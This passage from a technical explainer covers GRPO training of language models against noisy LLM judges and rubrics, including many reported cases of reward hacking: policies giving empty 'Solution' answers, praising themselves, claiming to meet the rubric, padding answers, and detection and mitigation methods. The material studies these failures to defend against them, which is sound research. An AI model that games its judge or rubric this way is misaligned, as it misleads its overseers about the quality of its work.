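| Standard deviation of true quality | Share of score variance due to error | Right sign, one judgement | Right sign, average of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 96% | 58% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 86% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

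For nearly identical poems, the direction is right only slightly more often than chance. The figures are even lower for answers closer to the average, which make up most of the group.

Errors of this size are realistic. Zheng and colleagues had three judges score travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then score reordered or reworded versions of each plan with the same content. For medium- and high-quality plans for eight people, rewording alone gave the scores a standard deviation of about 1 point on a 1-to-10 scale. One judge raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order of the travellers in the plan changed.

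### Scaling by group, by batch or not at all

Dr. GRPO drops the scaling. Every advantage keeps its sign, but the advantages in the group of similar poems, where the sign is mostly due to chance, become about a third as large as those in the other group.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used 10,000 chatbot requests, eight rollouts per request and a reward model. Their method, DARLING, multiplies the quality score by a measure of how much an answer differs in meaning from the others in its group, and they also tried a simpler version that counts unusual phrases. The first benchmark adjusts for answer length, and the second adjusts for length and formatting:

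| Reward | AlpacaEval, with scaling | AlpacaEval, without | ArenaHard creative writing, with scaling | ArenaHard creative writing, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality only | 48.7 | 52.6 | 61.1 | 68.1 |
| Quality and unusual phrases | 48.5 | 53.8 | 65.3 | 71.9 |
| Quality and difference in meaning | 51.6 | 55.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 |

Results were better without the scaling in five of the six comparisons. In maths, where a rule gave correct rewards of 0 or 1, dropping it made little difference. Both results fit the theory, but Li and colleagues didn't vary the amount of noise. Dropping the scaling also changes the size of the updates and the weight of each prompt, and either change could have improved results for reasons unrelated to noise.

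Dropping the scaling is not always best. Without it, the model in the GDPO experiments never learned the required format. Zhu and Kang found that Dr. GRPO did no better than ordinary GRPO when half the answer keys were wrong, which is unsurprising because a wrong key produces large differences in score rather than near ties.

A compromise is to subtract each group's average and then divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If the batch contained only the two groups of poems, the divisor would be about 1.17 for both. This would keep the average size of an update under control, while the advantages among the similar poems would remain a third as large as the others. That difference is lost if the software has already scaled each group, as GDPO does before it normalises across the batch. Like Dr. GRPO, batch-wide scaling also has the drawback of giving more weight to prompts with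 widely spread scores.

### Judging each answer several times

Averaging several independent scores divides the variance of the error by the number of scores. In the table of signs, four judgements help a lot when the error is about as large as the differences in quality. They help little with near ties, where reaching 86% would take 25 judgements per answer. Giving groups of nearly tied answers less weight takes less compute than collecting that many judgements.

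If a judge accepts or rejects each answer, taking the majority vote of three judgments lowers error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 to about 0.10 and 0.03. When half the answers are good, this raises the advantage gap from 1.41 to 1.74 but requires three times as many judge calls. A trainer could instead use the extra computation for more prompts, since random errors also cancel over many updates.

Both calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the judges Zheng and colleagues tested, gave the same score each time it scored the same text, so a test that only repeated the question would have found no noise. Its scores still changed when they reworded the plan. Averaging over reworded versions would reduce this kind of error, but it would not remove preferences that appear in every version.

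Part of the instability came from the judge changing how much weight it gave each traveller. Zheng and colleagues therefore set the weights from the request before scoring, and had the judge assess each traveller's satisfaction separately. A 30-billion-parameter policy trained with GRPO on this reward scored 7.07 for how well its plans served the group, against 6.50 for a policy trained on a single overall score and 6.17 before training. The new reward also relied more on exact checks of facts and constraints, so steadier weights may explain only part of the gain.

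### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows the error rates, a standard correction replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b},$$

which equals the true reward on average. With rates of 0.2 and 0.1, acceptance becomes worth 1.14 and rejection −0.29. El Mansouri and colleagues point out that this does nothing in ordinary GRPO, because standard-deviation scaling cancels it. In Dr. GRPO it has an effect, but a limited one. The researchers used the same two rates for every prompt, so the correction multiplied every advantage by the same number (1.43 in this example). A trainer could do the same by giving the reward more weight relative to the drift penalty, or by taking larger steps.

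The researchers estimated the error rates of existing reward models on 20% of the training data, for which they had correct answers, and trained small policies on the rest. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points on school maths problems and by 0.1 and 1.5 points on programming problems. Some of these gains may come from the larger effective weight on the reward. In a test with artificial noise, a Llama model trained with the correction reached 71.0%, compared with 65.7% with no noise, which suggests that the original settings were too conservative.

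For ordinary GRPO, they also estimated what the standard deviation would have been without errors and divided by that. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.1% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 75.2% with another. The simple correction should have made no difference, but when they used it with the first reward model, accuracy fell to 72.8%. If the software followed the formula, that 3.7-point drop is chance variation between runs, and it is larger than either gain.

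Corrections of this kind assume that the error rates are the same for all questions. Zhu and Kang tried another one, gave it the true overall error rate, and found no consistent benefit when half the answer keys were wrong. DAPO and the other variants they tested didn't solve the problem either, and all of them ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with correct answers.

### From maths and code to judged tasks

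Nearly all experiments that control the amount of noise use mathematics, programming or database queries, because researchers must know the right answers to add a known number of errors. Zhu and Kang say that the effect on open-ended tasks is untested, and Rad and colleagues leave creative writing scored by a judge to future work.

Trainers could still apply the theory by having people rate a sample of the policy's own answers and estimating how often the judge accepts good ones and bad ones. They would need separate estimates for different kinds of prompt, since a judge that is reliable on recipes may be useless on poems. The estimates would also go out of date as the policy's answers change. Training on Python can tolerate 20% random errors, but that doesn't justify using a judge that disagrees with people 20% of the time, because its disagreements probably follow a pattern.

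When people want different things, $J$ may not have a single value. In the rent example, suppose a judge accepts 90% of answers that make a recommendation and 10% of those that don't. $J$ is then 0.8 for the 60 people in 100 who want a recommendation and −0.8 for the other 40. The average is 0.16, so training would favour recommendations. Longer training would only make the answers worse for those 40 people.

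## Which of a judge's weaknesses a model learns to exploit

Any feature of an answer that reliably raises the score can spread during training. Suppose a judge adds a point to every wedding speech that ends by promising there won't be a dry eye in the house. The bonus has no effect on training until the policy writes such a line. If 2% of its speeches contain one, about 15% of groups of eight include at least one of those speeches. The line tends to lift that speech above its group's average, so GRPO makes the line more likely and more groups contain it. The advantage disappears only when nearly every speech has the line.

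A judge's weakness affects training only if the policy produces answers that exploit it and the judge scores them above the other answers in the group. Judges have many weaknesses, but a policy may learn to exploit only one or two of them in a single training run.

### Known weaknesses of judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, catalogue twelve biases, including preferences for length, flattery, confident wording, citations and attractive formatting. To test biases of style, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a model remove the feature being tested from the better answer and add it to the worse one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Manipulating length overturned 66% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's correct verdicts and 11% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Manipulating flattery and agreement overturned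 40% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's and 8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

Some of these changes are due to chance. Over all twelve tests, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. A judge's accuracy on unaltered pairs is also a poor guide to its biases. Two reward models each picked the better answer in 83% of those pairs, but the alterations overturned 11% of one model's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

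Judges have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured longer answers, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Newer judges also have different weaknesses from older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, compared with 37 and 21 for two older judges. All five marked down padded answers, but they reacted to emotional tone and citations at least as strongly as the older judges did.

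The citations in this test were invented, so marking them down may have been sensible. But if a judge also marks down real citations, a policy trained on its scores could learn to stop citing sources.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested judges that output a probability for each answer instead of text. Cues such as a citation or a claimed majority opinion often moved the probability by more than 0.1 without changing which answer won. A trainer who checked only the winners would miss these shifts, but a model trained with GRPO would learn from them if the probability were the reward.

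Small judges can be easy to exploit on subjective tasks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge wrote implausibly long monologues, kept reaffirming what the other speaker had said, asked needless questions, and put several alternative replies in brackets. Filters and a reward for length prevented some of these habits but led to others. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report of policies that learned to add long, favourable evaluations of their own answers to fool a rubric-based judge.

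### Empty answers that judges accept

A cruder weakness is that a judge may accept a response that contains no solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on questions with known answers, using Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to compare each response to the reference answer. The run collapsed, and responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy wrote openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:" with no solution after them, and the judge kept marking these as correct.

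The researchers then gave several judges ten responses of this kind, including a blank space and a colon, on five sets of questions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted them 67% of the time on average, GPT-4o 15% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12%. The same Qwen model was right 94% of the time on a standard test of ordinary responses. A validation set of ordinary answers can't reveal this problem because it contains no responses of this kind.

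A larger judge was not safer, since the smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, accepted only 13% of the empty responses. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the large model's acceptance rate to 51% but raised the small model's to 40%. Hiding the question from the judge worked better on maths, cutting the large model's rate on school arithmetic from 88% to zero. This may be because a judge that sees the question solves it and then marks its own solution. A trainer couldn't use this fix for wedding speeches, because the judge needs to see the request.

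Retraining the judge also worked. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses and still agreed closely with people on ordinary responses.

### Planting a weakness

In a normal run, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of the answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases one at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one copy of Qwen3.5-27B scores each answer against a rubric and another checks for a chosen feature. The reward is

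$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $b$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were particular words, a kind closing remark, praise of the answer itself and a fixed layout in three parts. Two of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean ones by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on instruction following and on health questions, with a separate run for each of the four features on each task. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. In those runs, the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The policy did not learn to exploit kind closings in instruction following or the three-part layout in health. They suggest that these features are rare in those tasks, so the policy may have needed more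 training to discover them.

They dated the onset to the first step at which the total reward was well ahead of the clean score and many of the highest-scoring answers had the feature. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The required lead of 0.08 to 0.12 means 16% to 24% of answers were earning the 0.5 bonus. The onset therefore marks when a feature had spread, and quality need not have fallen by then.

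| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health | Kind closing | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

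### Why some weaknesses take longer to find

The odds ratio in the table measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers, meaning those with a clean score above 0.5. It is the odds of finding the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of finding it in any other answer, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. With a ratio of 0.53, for example, a feature found in 10% of the other answers would appear in about 5.6% of the good ones.

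Within each task, features with higher odds ratios spread sooner. If good health advice often ends with a kind remark, rewarding the advice also reinforces the remark. Early in training, self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so the clean part of the reward discouraged it.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs that didn't control for how common each feature was at the start. Self-praise may have spread late simply because it was rare. The size of the bonus also mattered. When the researchers raised the bonus for particular words in health answers from 0.3 to 1.0, the onset moved from step 133 to step 70.

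Once a feature caught on, it usually spread fast. In the health run that rewarded particular words, the share of answers with the feature rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. But the three-part layout took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, and changing the bonus made almost no difference. The layout seems to have been harder to write. When asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the words every time, the kind closing 99% of the time and self-praise 95% of the time, but the layout only 66% of the time. GRPO can reinforce only successful attempts, so a pattern that the policy often gets wrong should spread more slowly. However, the study had only one difficult feature, so something else about the layout could be responsible.

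### What the hacking cost

Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training without a planted bias raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All six runs in which the model learned to exploit a planted bias scored below the unbiased runs. The health runs that learned stock words or kind closings still finished slightly above the starting model, whereas the runs that learned self-praise finished well below it on both tasks.

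The problem could have gone unnoticed on a more general benchmark. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the policy that learned to praise its own answers on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, while the unbiased run scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the evaluating model happened to favor the same habits.

### Dating the onset from training logs

They also built an agent that reads training logs to find when hacking began. It sees the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what changed, and counts how often the suspected pattern appears at various steps to narrow down when it took hold. The best version's estimates differed from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the slowly spreading layout, which it dated to step 383 instead of 301.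 A simpler monitor that read samples from 16 fixed steps failed to detect the hacking in three of the six runs.

Comparing only the beginning and end of training isn't enough. An early version of the agent did this in one run and put the start of hacking at step 631 instead of 116. All six test runs contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a run without it.

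### Exposure: how often a pattern earns a reward

CHERRL chose the judge's weakness in advance, but a real judge has several, and anyone training a model against it needs to know which one the policy will exploit. Testing the judge alone may not reveal this. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that verifiers that write out their reasoning were highly vulnerable to simple tricks, while those that output a verdict directly resisted them. But in the paper's training runs, the policy exploited one vulnerable judge and not another that had failed similar tests.

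Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose that what matters is how many rewards a pattern collects at the start of training. They define its exposure as

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,a,$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts per training step, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern, and $a$ is the judge's false-positive rate for that pattern. In one of their runs, the policy wrote 256 rollouts per step. About 2.1% of its answers consisted of a claim that advanced algorithms had confirmed the result, and the judge accepted 61% of these, so the exposure was 3.3 rewards per step. Another 0.6% promised a proof without giving one. The judge accepted 90% of those, but the exposure was only 1.35. The policy exploited the first pattern from step 60, even though the second fooled the judge more reliably.

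The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on maths problems with whole-number answers, using seven judges that compared its answers with reference answers. They studied 14 known patterns, from a lone opening brace to fake system messages. The policy almost never produced these naturally, so the researchers added them to its supervised fine-tuning data. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated the shares between runs. This let them change how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often the judge accepted it.

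The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first one it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by false-positive rate alone identified the right one in 6 of those runs, and ranking them by frequency alone did so in 2. Patterns with more exposure took over sooner, and none with an exposure below 1.92 took over within 300 steps. In six more runs, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They recorded their predictions beforehand and were right every time about which pattern would come first and roughly when.

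Blocking a known pattern gives limited protection. When Lyu and colleagues automatically rejected the pattern that had become dominant in an earlier run, another replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. Exposure predicts only which pattern becomes dominant first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook the first one, because by then the average answer in a group was already an accepted exploit.

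### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

In twelve pairs of runs, the researchers kept the judge and starting policy the same and changed only the prompts. In seven pairs the policy exploited the judge on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. The judges accepted the planted patterns equally often on hard and easy problems.

The difference comes from GRPO's comparison within the group. The judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard prompts and nearly two thirds on easy ones. As with any rare success, an accepted exploit on a hard prompt gets a large advantage, here 1.7 to 2.0, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of all answers, a pattern's average advantage is roughly

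$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time gets an average advantage of about 1 when $q$ is 21%. When $q$ is 64%, its average advantage is slightly below zero, because an honest attempt is more likely to succeed than the exploit. This also explains one wrong prediction in the blocking experiments. The predicted pattern had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of all answers, so the pattern had almost no advantage.

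A judge of wedding speeches could create the same conditions if its pass mark were so high that few speeches reached it without tricks. Any speech that passed by using a trick would then receive a large advantage.

### Where the starting policy gets its habits

The exposure study doesn't show that these patterns would arise without being planted. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy matched any of them, and control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every match, the policy would have received fewer than 0.03 rewards per step from them. At that rate, it would take over 10,000 steps to collect 300 rewards, about the number that patterns typically needed before they took over. Judges also differ in what they accept. Of two Qwen models released in 2026, one accepted a lone opening brace on 85% of problems, while the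 other accepted almost none of the strings.

Supervised fine-tuning can accidentally teach a model to tell the judge how good its answer is. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO and a rubric to train policies on open-ended science questions. One policy was first fine-tuned on answers from a teacher model that could see the rubric. After 600 steps of GRPO, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers for referring to the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length. One answer got full marks after claiming to be at least 7,000 words long and to meet the rubric's criteria. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

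Another policy was first trained on its own answers, with the teacher guiding each token. After GRPO, only 1.7% of its answers were flagged, and its score barely changed when they were regraded. Both policies trained against the same judge, so the difference came from how they were trained before GRPO. This fits the exposure account, although the two methods also differ in other ways, such as how varied the policy's answers remain.

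### Auditing a judge before training

A trainer could run a similar audit for wedding speeches by sampling a few thousand from the starting policy, listing the recurring features, and counting how often each appears. The trainer would then add each feature to some speeches, remove it from others, and measure the change in the judge's score. With graded scores, a natural replacement for exposure is the feature's frequency multiplied by that change, measured in standard deviations of a typical group. Suppose 2% of speeches include praise for the speech itself, which raises the score by 1.5 standard deviations, and 30% flatter the couple excessively, which raises it by 0.2. The products are 0.03 and 0.06, so flattery would be the greater early concern despite its smaller effect on each speech. Nobody has shown that this version predicts hacking on subjective tasks.

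An audit could help a trainer choose between judges, or remove a bad habit from the supervised data before GRPO amplifies it. It would also show how much subjective tasks differ from the maths experiments. Policies almost never answer a maths problem with a lone brace, but they often write long, flattering or emotional speeches. The lack of exploitation in the unseeded maths runs therefore gives little reassurance to a trainer whose judge favours those qualities.

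The audit can't rule out hacking. It covers only the features someone thought to test. A pattern missing from 4,000 samples could still appear in up to about 1 in 1,300 answers. A trainer would also have to repeat the audit as the policy's answers change.

False positives are also harder to identify on subjective tasks. A lone brace is never the answer to a maths problem, but a kind closing may improve a piece of advice for one reader and irritate another. People would have to compare responses with and without the closing, and they may disagree. Testing the judge for biases also wouldn't reveal what its rubric leaves out, because a judge can apply an incomplete rubric perfectly.

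## How rubric scores rise while answers get worse

Rubric scores can rise while answers get worse for two reasons. The judge may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, for example by giving a wedding speech 3 points for a toast it never proposes. Or the judge may mark every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters, as with the dull speech that met every criterion. A more accurate judge would fix only the first problem.

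Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in other runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had a rubric from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics written by language models. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the answers on the same criteria, but its scores were not used as rewards.

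On the starting model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% of both. Most of the weak judge's errors favored the policy. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

### Credit for unmet criteria

To track the first failure, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned to get credit for. They compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and calculated

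$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w N J}{\sum w N}.$$

The sums run over all criteria for 300 test prompts, and $w$ is a criterion's weight. $N$ is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and $J$ is 1 if all three reference judges reject it. If the training judge newly credits criteria worth 20 points and all three reference judges reject criteria worth 8 of those points, the rate is 40%.

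| Training judge | Medical | Science |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise when trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

The rate may overstate how much the policy's behaviour changed, because it counts every criterion whose mark changes from no to yes, even when the change comes from an inconsistent judge. Once real improvement slows, these judge errors make up a larger share of the new credit, even if the policy exploits the judge no more than before.

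Other measurements confirm that the weak judge's rewards became misleading. In the medical run, the panel's score rose from 24.6% to 37.9% by step 250, then fell to 36.0% by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, which uses criteria written by doctors, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 but ended at 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain (a quarter, according to the paper). The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 31.6%.

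The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, using language models to explain and classify each one:

| Marking error | Share of cases | How it might look in a wedding speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The rubric asks for a story about the couple and what it shows about them, and the speech has only the story |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The speech ends warmly, so the judge credits a toast |
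| Matching the topic instead of the requirement | 29.4% | A story about marriage in general passes as a story about this couple |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same. A trainer could prevent some errors of the first type by splitting compound criteria. For the second type, the trainer could require the judge to quote the passage that justifies each credit. Wang and colleagues used this rule when they regraded the science answers that contained boasts about their own correctness.

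Newer judges can also give credit for missing content. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B on HealthBench prompts with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as judge. The training reward rose while scores from three stronger judges fell. Some answers received credit for required information that they omitted entirely, which the paper calls "vacuous credit".

### What correct marking misses

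For the second failure, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When the reference panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
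| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the result because they mostly rewarded answers for including things. Inclusion criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

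Suppose a rubric gives 90 points for inclusion and 10 for avoidance. An answer that earns half of the inclusion points and all of the avoidance points scores 55. A longer version that earns 60% of the inclusion points but half of the avoidance points scores 59. If both are in the same group, GRPO favours the longer one.

After training, the model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, up from 2,086, and contained more false claims. The number of inclusion criteria met was correlated with the number of false claims (0.20) but not with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The answers may have contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

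"Without a rubric" is also a slight exaggeration, because the instructions told the judges to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual correctness, and count false claims. A long answer would therefore lose marks on several scales, even if its error rate stayed the same. A patient might still prefer the shorter answer, but the size of the reversal depends partly on these instructions.

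The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and its answers lengthened less. Avoidance criteria make up 22.5% of HealthBench's rubric weight, but the model was trained on RubricHub, so this result doesn't show that training on more balanced rubrics would help.

### When easy points replace important ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar reversal and attributes it to the way trainers add up criteria. An answer that misses the one decision that matters can make up the lost points by meeting easy, minor criteria. For example, a medical answer might earn as many points for reminding someone to drink water as for telling them to go to hospital.

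In a test on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, adding a mention of a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A harmless paraphrase changed it by about 1 point.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly:

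| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Added up, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Added up, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

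A failure clause cancels all of a group's points if the answer does something unacceptable, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping the criteria helped, but so did asking the judge for one overall mark, which also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. A stronger drift penalty restored appropriateness only by nearly stopping the policy from learning. Every trained policy in the table remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

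The same paper contains the most relevant result for subjective tasks. Two judges compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric, after training with added-up criteria in four areas:

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna prefers the untrained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

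On writing tasks, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, so rubric training doesn't inevitably make answers worse. The paper suggests that models trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of appending it, but doesn't establish the cause. The small starting model may also have been a poor writer with plenty of room to improve. Both judges could also be biased toward longer stories, and only human readers could rule that out.

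### A reference score that peaks and falls

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked the divergence during training. They trained Qwen3 models on RubricHub's medical and science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on other prompts and had both GPT-4o-mini and a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score its answers. The reference judge cost 20 times as much, so they could afford it for occasional tests but not for rewarding every rollout.

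For the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, the reference score and the training judge's score both rose at first. The reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same test answers climbed to 72%. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The reference judges are also language models, so their marks need checking too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion marks in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect. The panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3, similar to the agreement between human experts in earlier studies. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

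These figures favor the panel over the weak judge, but only by a few points. The strong training judge scored about 80 in both fields, as high as the panel's members, so when it disagrees with the panel, the panel may be wrong. The experts also marked individual criteria on answers from older models and didn't compare whole answers, so the human figures don't validate the 78.4% preference for the original model.

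Yang and colleagues offer a separate argument based on the shape of the curves. If the reference judge's score is true quality $Q(t)$ plus a constant bias $b$, then

$$S(t) = Q(t) + b, \qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{dQ}{dt}.$$

A constant bias shifts every score by the same amount, so a falling score means falling quality. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't cover a bias that varies with the answers. For example, if the judge subtracts $c$ points for each extra 1,000 characters and answers keep getting longer, the score can fall while quality stays the same.

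In this case, the answers themselves suggest a real decline. Late in the science run, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every one hit the length limit. But the four-task comparison shows that the result can depend heavily on the reference judge. On the same pairs of science answers, one judge almost always preferred the trained model, while the other almost always preferred the original.

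### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric dropout removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. A policy that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "is well organised" gets no reward for the summary on steps where that criterion is dropped. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so dropout needs no extra judge calls.

All rollouts in a group must be scored on the same selection of criteria, which changes only at the next step. The earlier wedding speech earned 11 of 14 points because it had no toast. Suppose two identical copies of it were in one group, and the trainer dropped the toast criterion for one and the story criterion for the other. The first would earn 11 of 11 points (1.00) and the second 6 of 9 (0.67), so GRPO would reinforce one copy and discourage the other.

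The table gives the reference judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, with late scores averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late | Science, peak | Science, late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout improved the late scores by up to 7 points in science and 2 in medicine, or 3 for a smaller medical policy. Rates of 30% to 50% generally worked best, and a rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout. The medical gains could be due to chance, because in the one setting where the researchers trained twice with the same dropout method, the two runs ended 3.1 points apart.

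Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5% in science, about 10 points more than the best late result with dropout. Dropout may have failed to prevent the decline because, before standard-deviation scaling, randomly dropping a share $f$ of the criteria multiplies the expected advantage by $1-f$ and leaves its direction unchanged. It also adds noise, mostly for answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Training therefore still reinforces an exploit that has a positive expected advantage, but less consistently.

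Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method further. If two criteria both reward tidy structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved the reference score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout can also remove an important prohibition. Whenever the selection leaves out the joke criterion, the speech with the joke scores 10 out of 10 and the one without it scores 7. A trainer could exempt such criteria from dropout, though Yang and colleagues didn't test this. And dropout can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric.

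### Penalising unnecessary and false content

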